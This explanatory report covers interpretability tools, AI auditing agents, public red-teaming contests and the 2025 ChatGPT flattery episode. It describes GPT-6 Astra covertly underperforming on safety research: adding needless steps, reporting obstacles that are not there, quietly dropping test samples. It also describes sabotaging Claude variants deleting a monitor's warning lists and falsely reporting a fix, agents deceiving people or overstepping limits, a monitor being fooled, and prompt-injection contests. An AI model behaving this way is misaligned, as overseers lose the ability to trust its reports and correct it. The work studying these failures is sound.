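Neuronpedia is the easiest of the four to use because it is a website. According to its *Introduction*, it requires "no setup and no GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI models. Visitors can search for features, test them on their own text, and change a model's output by strengthening or weakening them. They can also look up 8.6 million neurons in ten models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) added a way to explore graphs that partly reveal the steps an open model took towards an answer.

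The number of people who use these tools is hard to estimate. Neuronpedia began as a game in which players explained what parts of a model responded to. It collected more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's own. In early 2024 it dropped the game to focus on researchers. If the average player wrote ten explanations, about 1,000 people took part.

A more recent clue is the number of people who have bookmarked Neuronpedia's code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Ecosyste.ms listed 794 in April 2026, while SourcePulse's *neuronpedia* lists 1,179. Many visitors to the website never look at its code, and many people who bookmark code never run it. If the website has a thousand regular users, that is about eight times the 122 FTEs McAleese counted at interpretability organisations, though most of those users probably spend only part of their working week on it.

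### Finding a feature and switching it off

Suppose a newcomer wants to know what makes a Gemma model flatter people. On Neuronpedia, they search for "praise" and open a feature with a promising label. Its page shows the passages that activated it most strongly. They type in sentences with deserved and undeserved praise to see which words activate it. Then they ask the model to judge a business plan with a fatal flaw, once normally and once with the feature subtracted from the activations, and compare the answers. This might take an hour and requires no programming.

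The first problem for a newcomer is that a feature's label may be wrong. A feature labeled "praise" might really respond to product reviews. One that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a history of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Different teams also produced conflicting maps of the same model. An autoencoder can even extract features that look readable from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

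The next decision is how much to subtract. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as a sum of features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction, and each a is how active the feature is at that moment. Switching off feature k means subtracting exactly aₖdₖ. If the newcomer picks a fixed strength much larger than aₖ, they push the model past zero, towards the feature's opposite. The model may then become rude about every plan, and the newcomer learns little about where its flattery came from.

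Sometimes the model writes nonsense or doesn't change at all. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* explains that the method assumes a concept lies along a straight line in the activations, when it may lie along a curve. In its example, a model tracks a car's position on a hill. Moving in a straight line between the activations for two positions garbled the output at some points and made the car jump at others. Another reason may be that the feature has little influence on the rest of the network. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will affect behaviour.

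An experienced researcher would therefore also subtract several random features at the same strength. If these reduce the flattery just as much, the experiment has only disrupted the model. The tools make the experiment much quicker to run, but the newcomer still has to think of this check.

### Asking about activations in ordinary language

Newer methods have a language model put the activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about what was going on inside another model. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. The researcher records an activation v from the original model, inserts it at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt and types a question. At the placeholder, the oracle's own activation h becomes

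h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This adds v, scaled to the same length as h. Training took 10 chip-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion, or about $30 and $270 at $3 per chip-hour.

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how often oracles are right. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and another model that followed hidden instructions. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech ran the secret-word test on four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues asked harder questions, such as why a model was about to abandon its approach to a maths problem.

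| What the oracle had to identify | Right answers |
|---|---:|
| Secret word, first test | 21% |
| Secret word, four oracles | 17–65% |
| Hidden instruction | 59% |
| Reason for changing approach | about 10% |
| Same, leaving out answers a model could guess from the text | about 5% |

The 21 percent was well above the 4 percent from the best earlier method that looked inside the model. But an auditor who acted on such answers would usually be wrong, and the oracle's stated confidence would not help identify the errors. One oracle gave 100 percent confidence to both a right and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue". Asking twenty times and counting how often the same answer came back worked much better. The right answer came back 75 percent of the time and the wrong one 10 percent.

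The user also has to know which layer's activations to give the oracle. One of the oracles was right 41 percent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6 percent with activations from halfway. Accuracy rose, and in some cases more than doubled, when Torrielli and colleagues had the oracle score a list of 20 candidate words. Auditors who don't yet know what is wrong with a model seldom have such a list.

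Jakkli and colleagues found about half the answers too vague or generic to be useful. They also suspected that some correct answers reflected nearby words rather than the model's internal state, since much of an oracle's training consists of reconstructing the text around an activation. To test this, they collected 54 neutral phrases that a model had written both when it had all the information for a problem and when some was missing. The oracle classified both situations the same way in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

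Oracles can still detect things that the text doesn't show. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations slightly towards pirate talk, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the output. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data leads to modest but significant reductions in vagueness and false answers.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need a question. One copy of a model, the verbaliser V, describes an activation in words. Another, the reconstructor R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

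‖h − R(V(h))‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. Researchers using an oracle would have had to think to ask about this, which seems unlikely.

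But the descriptions contain many false claims. For example, a description may name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in a text. They could check only claims about the text, since nobody can look up what a model was "thinking".

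*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description of an activation can be false even when the activation can be rebuilt accurately from it. Suppose the description is "a flawed business plan, which the model has decided to praise anyway". If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, the reconstruction doesn't test whether the second half is true, and the second half is what an auditor cares about.

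A stricter test is to edit the description, turn it back into an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Anthropic's researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. The model's line changed to match about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. This result supports the description of the planned rhyme, but an auditor would have to repeat the test for each important claim.

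The method is also too slow for long transcripts. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens, which would take a person about 250 hours to read. Many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were far longer than 10,000 tokens. Reading a description takes no mathematics, but the auditor still has to decide which activations to look at.

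### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that much of a network may be readable without autoencoders. Neurons are small units in a network that become more or less active depending on the input. Researchers had long believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Because of this mixing, they trained autoencoders to find cleaner features.

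Cammarata thinks one neuron responds to pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it is also active for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

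The estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B is about 90 percent, according to the essay as quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*. This estimate counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Another 7 percent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

The jump from 1.7 to 90 percent comes partly from a change in what counts as success, and thezvi warns that the figures aren't directly comparable. In 2022, people could already quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35 percent of the neurons in an Anthropic experiment, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Cammarata counts a neuron that responds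 to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" as having one central job with offshoots, while a stricter judge might count two jobs.

Other research supports a weaker version of the claim. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced the steps of its computations using neurons alone. Researchers who work this way don't have to train an autoencoder first.

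Readable neurons could also change which skills the work requires. One neuron in a frontier model responded to a seemingly random mixture of "pr", strings of computer code and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found that they were "pr" words too. A curious person with a chatbot could have done that without knowing any linear algebra. But someone good at finding common threads can find one in almost anything, so they would also need to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron, as with the dobermann.

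Labelling every neuron in a model by hand is impractical. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. At one minute per pole, labelling them would take one person about 27 working years, so AI has to do most of it while people check samples. Outsiders can also run experiments on every neuron. *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, comes from an experiment that pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4 percent of the replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI.

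Cammarata expects progress to speed up as researchers understand more of a network, as in a crossword, where each answer helps with the ones that cross it. On this view, understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean W. Ball of OpenAI imagines that if researchers solved interpretability, developers could turn down a model's tendency to cheat or deceive and monitor it in use with something like a continuous brain scan. Ball also warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about what follows.

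Nanda called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could, when active together, be part of a plan to take over the world. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion possible pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons. Even the 2 to 4 percent of poles that remain unexplained amount to between 65,000 and 130,000.

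The crossword argument is a good reason to expect faster discoveries, but Nanda's objection is stronger when an auditor has to show that a model contains nothing dangerous. Partial understanding can still be very useful. Anthropic, for example, found the cause of the Russian answers using descriptions that were often wrong in their details.

### From open models to closed ones

Interpretability methods carry over from open to closed models more easily than maps of a model's features do. Researchers can't use a list of Gemma's features to find where Claude represents flattery, so each model needs its own map or verbaliser. But Karvonen and colleagues used largely the same method to build oracles for three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic developed its natural language autoencoders on Claude, then released versions for open models that anyone can try on Neuronpedia.

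A method that helps with an open model may help less with a frontier model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the open Qwen3-8B model to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the questions, Qwen did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions could improve its answers less. Testing the method only on Qwen could therefore lead someone to overestimate its value for Claude, at least on these tasks.

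Some faults exist only in a particular closed model. Nobody could have found the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers by studying Gemma. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the strongest closed ones, and outsiders can't study unreleased models at all. When an open model catches up with today's best closed one, it will have different weights and probably different faults, and the closed model's developer will have moved on to a newer model.

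The free tools may therefore increase the number of people who can interpret at least one large model from hundreds to thousands, while barely changing the number who can interpret the strongest models. For auditing closed models, the tools are useful mainly because they help people learn the work and test methods before they get access. A company that hires one of these people, or lets them in as an evaluator, then has less to teach them.

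Plain-language methods could also make limited access more useful. A company could let outside evaluators request descriptions of a closed model's activations without giving them the activations or the weights. This would let people who can't work with activations directly take part. But they would depend on a verbaliser that the company had trained and could adjust. Someone inside, such as METR's team at Anthropic, would have to check that its descriptions didn't leave out what the company wanted to hide.

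## AI agents that audit other models

The free tools for open models make experiments quicker, but someone still has to plan them, run them and interpret the results. An auditing agent is an AI system that does many of these steps. A person tells it what to look for in another model, and it runs the tests and reports what it finds. If these agents work well, a few hundred experts could audit far more models than they do now.

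### From a suspicion to a score

Anthropic released the best-known auditing agent, Petri, as free software in October 2025. One of the example hypotheses in *Petri* (2025) is that a chatbot endorses bad ideas when the user claims to be an expert. To test this, an evaluator writes a "seed", a few sentences of instructions in ordinary language. The seed might tell the agent to play a retired banker, show the chatbot a business plan with a fatal flaw, and ask whether to invest the banker's savings in it.

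An auditor model then plays the banker and makes up everything else the chatbot sees, such as the spreadsheet attached to the plan. If the chatbot answers cautiously, the auditor can keep pushing, or rewind the conversation and try another approach. The auditor can also write the first few words of the chatbot's reply and see how the chatbot continues.

Another model, the judge, reads the finished transcript. It picks out quotations, writes a summary, and scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The judge invented fewer details when it quoted the transcript before summarising it. The evaluator sorts the transcripts by score, reads the most worrying ones, and rewrites the seed if the conversations look unrealistic.

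For the release, Anthropic tried 111 seeds on 14 models, with five models each acting as the auditor, which produced 555 transcripts for each model tested. These transcripts are often tens of thousands of tokens long. At 20,000 tokens, or 15,000 words, each would take an hour to read, so one person would need more than a quarter of a working year to read all 555.

Some agents also look inside the model. In July 2025, Anthropic described an investigator agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one case, it used those tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher named, and a third held hundreds of probing conversations at once.

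### How often the agents are right

Anthropic tried its investigator agent on the model from its human auditing game, which had been trained to conceal its objective. AuditBench allows broader comparisons because it has 56 models, covering 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each one, and two methods of training the models not to disclose them.

| What the agent had to do | Success |
|---|---:|
| Find the objective from the human game, working alone | 13% |
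| Same, combining the findings of many agents | 42% |
| Write a test that separates models with a named behaviour from those without | 88% |
| Find planted behaviours through many conversations | 7 of 10 |
| AuditBench, with ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| AuditBench, with the best tool | 58% |
| AuditBench, hardest group of models, average over all tools | 22.2% |

The agents did best when a person had already named the behaviour. Finding an unknown one was much harder, partly because the investigator tended to stick to its first idea. Combining many agents' findings reduced this problem. The 13 and 42 percent figures may still overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had also used that model while developing it.

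AuditBench's success rates are also generous because a run counts as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses is right. A person following up the list might have to rule out nine wrong guesses before finding the right one. With ordinary chat, all ten guesses missed the planted behaviour in almost two thirds of runs, though some of those guesses may have described real quirks of the original model.

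The agents also missed problems even when they had good evidence. One model grew more excitable the longer a conversation lasted. Summaries from Petri described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents relied too much on these summaries. Agents that had them questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and found the planted behaviour slightly less often, in 30.9 percent of runs.

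### How many audits can one person supervise?

The best evidence on human hours comes from a blind test at Anthropic in January 2026. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of Claude, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

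Bowman judged all five models correctly, while the agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had nearly always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but the software lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Bowman also saw some worrying behaviour in the harmless models, but still judged them harmless.

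The sabotaging models were easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage. When a simulated employee asked one of them to fix a crashing safety monitor, it deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was solved.

Two hours for five models is 24 minutes per model. The British auditors in the sandbagging game spent 48 person-hours per model, though their task was much harder because the sandbagging models were hiding their abilities.

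The 24 minutes also leave out preparation and checking. Anthropic once needed about 15 minutes to write the seed and scoring program for an experiment that had originally taken more than an afternoon to build, though by then the researchers knew what design they wanted. Suppose an evaluator writes 70 new seeds for each model, at 15 minutes a seed, and then skims 100 transcripts that the judge considered harmless, at ten minutes each. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the figures are:

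| Work included | Hours per model | Models per person per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading the worst transcripts only | 0.4 | 5,000 |
| Also writing 70 new seeds | 17.9 | about 110 |
| Also skimming 100 "harmless" transcripts | 34.6 | about 58 |
| British sandbagging game | 48 | about 42 |

The agent's advantage over the British game shrinks from more than a hundredfold to about 40 percent once a person prepares new tests and checks the judge, so an evaluator who claims to supervise thousands of audits a year can't be checking much. The 40 percent figure understates what the agent adds, because the person also gets results from hundreds of situations that nobody could have tested by hand in that time.

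Computing adds little to the cost of a small audit. An AuditBench run ends after the agent has written 25,000 tokens, which would cost about 13 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million. Running the target model and reading its answers costs extra. A large investigation can cost far more, and the Hugging Face case involved $400,000 of model use.

### Why agents might close the gap

AI auditors are cheap to copy, and each copy can start with no memory of earlier audits. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs. At one run per working day, this would have taken about 47 years of human work. Each repeat audit of the same model would also have needed a new person, because anyone who had already audited it would remember what they found.

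Agents also improve with each new model, and AuditBench's agent ran on a small one. In a more recent experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to repair ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for those proposed by six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favours Claude, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals. But the ability to try more than 150 ideas is one of the main advantages of using an agent.

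A related result suggests that the agent may not have to be as capable as the model it works on. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of its safety gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72 percent in the released version. Repairing and auditing a model are different tasks, but both require running experiments on its behaviour and judging the results.

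Auditing agents are already in routine use. Anthropic has used one, Petri, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the institute built on Petri to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that outsiders will see the results as neutral.

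Copies of an auditing agent tend to miss the same things, which weakens the argument that auditing can be scaled up by running more of them. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and running it a thousand more times would have been a wasteful way to improve the odds. With a tool that a person had devised to make the model write the user's messages, the agent found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs, because the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

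Claude's repair methods also lacked variety. Of its proposals for fixing flattery, 98 percent used the same published technique. Claude tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4 percent). Another Claude model counted these attempts, so the true number may be higher.

### Where judgement is weak

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed what agents inside four leading AI companies could do. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. According to METR, they were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or understanding an adversary.

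An audit includes work that agents do well, such as running 700 tests and tabulating the scores, and work that they did badly, such as figuring out what a deceptive model would try to hide, and where. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. This is a serious problem in an auditor, because a report of "no problems found" looks the same whether or not the agent did the work.

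One part of METR's study shows that a skilled person can add to an audit. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would have found this much harder, because the monitors would probably have caught them planning it in their written reasoning.

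METR's finding covers models from February and March 2026, and newer models are more capable. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, which could show whether the newer models' judgement has improved as much as their programming.

### Tests that look like tests

Automated auditors can make it easy for a model to recognise a test. In the first version of Petri, the simulated users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as real ones. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared Petri's tests for cheating with transcripts of real use. The tests passed for real use 4.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that nobody could tell the difference. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the figure to 32.8 percent.

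Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seed scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3 percent in the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. But the more natural scenarios sometimes hid the temptation to misbehave so well that the model missed it. Petri's third version can test a model with the instructions and software it would have in real use.

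Apollo Research concluded that its tests of GPT-6 Astra were somewhat useless because the model was aware of being tested, Transformer reports. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of this awareness, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Models can also recognize tests written by people, but an automated auditor can repeat the same telltale habit across thousands of conversations.

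### The model that quietly did less

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Researchers had noticed in August that it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. A project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

To test this, OpenAI changed only the names, comments and documentation in programming tasks, so that the same code appeared to belong either to safety research or to work on making AI more capable. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that Astra completed 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16 percent in the capability version, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. This is some reassurance about the Hugging Face investigation, whose AI analysts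 ran on Sol.

An evaluator would be unlikely to notice such a gap in everyday work. Even with matched tasks, they would need about 490 checklist items in each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, assuming the items were independent.

Astra's written reasoning didn't reveal much either. When OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra openly refused or wrote that it would withhold help, the gap was still 4.7 percentage points. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI left out every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt. In employees' daily use, Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 percent of safety requests, compared with 0.11 percent of requests for capabilities research. At the 0.25 percent rate, an audit of 2,100 tasks would include about five such decisions, not counting cases where the reasoning gave no sign.

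OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. The company's simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious, because many safety tasks, such as teaching a model to evade a monitor, look harmful. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an exchange in which an OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that this was discomfort rather than a grand scheme. Neel Nanda replied that a well-aligned model would simply tell the user that it didn't want to help.

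Both points are reasonable, but whether an auditor discloses what it did matters more than why it did it. In one case, Astra removed some test samples from a safety evaluation without making this clear to the user. Whatever its reasons, an auditing agent that did this could make a dangerous model look safe. Auditing is also mostly the kind of work that made Astra uneasy, such as tricking models and provoking bad behaviour.

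The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that one of the programs scoring Astra's answers in training tended to favour secret withholding over open refusal or full help, but couldn't establish that this was the cause. Subtracting the effect of one training dataset from the finished model's weights removed the gap, although OpenAI doesn't use this method in normal training. The company is developing new tests and monitors for the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which would be a problem if it were used to audit other models.

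### What people still have to do

Somebody has to decide what an auditing agent should look for. Anthropic found that 2025 models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on a person's idea. Newer models are probably better at inventing scenarios, but a person still needs to check what is missing from an agent's list of suspected problems. A tester who has talked to people in a mental health crisis, for example, might think of situations that no one in a research lab would.

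People also have to check a sample, including transcripts that the judge considered harmless. If someone reads 100 of these, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent contain a problem they would recognise. In a set of 2,000, almost 60 could still contain one. Using judges from several companies helps a little. In Anthropic's first tests, GPT-5 rated some OpenAI models more leniently than other judges did.

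In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors often failed to catch sabotage, even though they used AI agents in 94 percent of their audits. Those who spent more on experiments were only slightly more likely to identify the main act of sabotage (a correlation of 0.18). This doesn't prove that extra experiments are useless, because auditors may have spent more on harder cases.

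Someone has to vouch for the result of an audit. A regulator can question an auditor or revoke a licence, and an evaluator that misses something obvious loses its reputation. An AI agent has no licence or reputation to lose, and its developer may be the company under audit. The person who signs the report therefore has to know how the agent reached its conclusion and what it didn't test.

This suggests that each audit will need fewer but more skilled people. Agents can do much of the test writing and first reading that junior researchers would otherwise do, but people will have to do the work that takes years to learn, such as noticing that a reassuring summary doesn't match the transcripts. The field may still need more experts overall, because companies release new models so often and use so many agents.

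Agents could also make it harder to train those experts, since reading hundreds of transcripts is one way beginners learn what misbehaviour looks like. Bowman's success shows what an experienced auditor can do in two hours with a good tool. Anthropic could give the same five models and 2,100 transcripts to first-year safety researchers and see how many catch all three saboteurs.

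## Ordinary users as testers

Like auditing agents, the public can help a small number of experts do more. Contest organisers have invited thousands of people to attack models, and OpenAI pays outsiders who report certain flaws. Users also find faults that nobody asked them to look for.

### DEF CON, 2023

In August 2023, about 2,500 people queued at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, to red-team chatbots, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. They could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a law. The eight models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies, as Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge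 of Security Vulnerabilities*.

Participants submitted a conversation when they thought they had succeeded, and graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42 percent. They accepted 58 of the 72 submissions from the three winners.

The chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules, but it was easy to get them to make false statements, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Many of the most successful attacks looked like normal use. Participants could get a model to agree with something false by speaking as an authority on the subject, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). An ordinary user who sounds confident could do the same by accident.

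In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), the White House expected the data to help researchers learn how well the companies' safeguards worked. The organisers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, and released a dataset the following year that developers could use as a benchmark. But the answers weren't labelled by company, and some models had extra layers of protection while others had little safety training. An outsider therefore can't tell from the data whose safeguards failed, or check whether that company later fixed them.

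Participants also preferred some challenges to others, holding 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 414 about whether a model would do something harmful in another language that it wouldn't do in English. Singapore's government and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge in November 2024 to address this kind of gap. *Event Report* (2024) explains that most earlier efforts had focused on the West, while harmful content differs between cultures.

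*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes public participation as useful both for finding flaws and for making people more aware of how AI systems can fail. The DEF CON organisers brought in 220 students from 18 states, who presumably learned something about these failures even if no company changed its model.

### Two larger contests

Gray Swan, a security start-up, has since run contests with cash prizes and many more attempts. In the first, in March and April 2025, participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for instance by leaking private data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants succeeded against every model and in every category of misbehaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which participants tried to take control of agents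 through instructions hidden in emails, files or web pages.

| | DEF CON, 2023 | Gray Swan, 2025 | Gray Swan, reported in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 2,244 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 8 | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 17,469 | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 2,702 | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $13,500 in computer chips | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the later contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with two or three for the other 414 people. One participant contributed every version of an attack that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

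Although the contest was open to everyone, most of the results came from the best 50 entrants, a group about twice the size of METR's technical staff. Admitting the other 414 was still useful, because the organisers couldn't have known in advance who the best 50 would be, and an open contest is a cheap way to find them. The two Gray Swan prize pools add up to $211,800, less than the lowest salary METR lists for running evaluations, though this excludes the cost of computing and Gray Swan's own staff.

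The contests still depended on experts to design the scenarios and decide what counted as a success. AI judges and other software did most of the scoring. In the later contest, participants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed almost three working years to judge them all.

### Bug bounties

Companies also pay people year-round to report flaws. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The top payout is now $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). But this programme covers conventional security flaws, such as a bug that gives someone access to data they shouldn't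 see.

In March 2026, OpenAI added a bounty for safety problems, such as text on a web page that hijacks an agent. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that the hijacking must work at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier for OpenAI's staff to confirm, but it excludes rare failures, which large numbers of users are good at finding. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.

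OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks separately. Since July 2026 it has offered up to $50,000 for a method that consistently defeats its model's biology safeguards, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The secrecy is sensible, since a published method could help someone make a weapon, but it limits this bounty to selected specialists.

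### How users caught the flattery

Neither kind of bounty was designed to catch the best-known fault that users found, which was ChatGPT's flattery. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well in the company's tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update felt off and started a Slack channel to discuss its flattery. OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no release test for flattery, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

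Complaints spread on social media that weekend. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Others posted more worrying examples, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied publicly that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Engadget reported in *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

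OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, less time than an audit usually takes.

Users had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings recorded that people liked an answer but left out the faults that other users described in their complaints. A company that only counts ratings can therefore conclude that users like the behaviour its more critical users object to.

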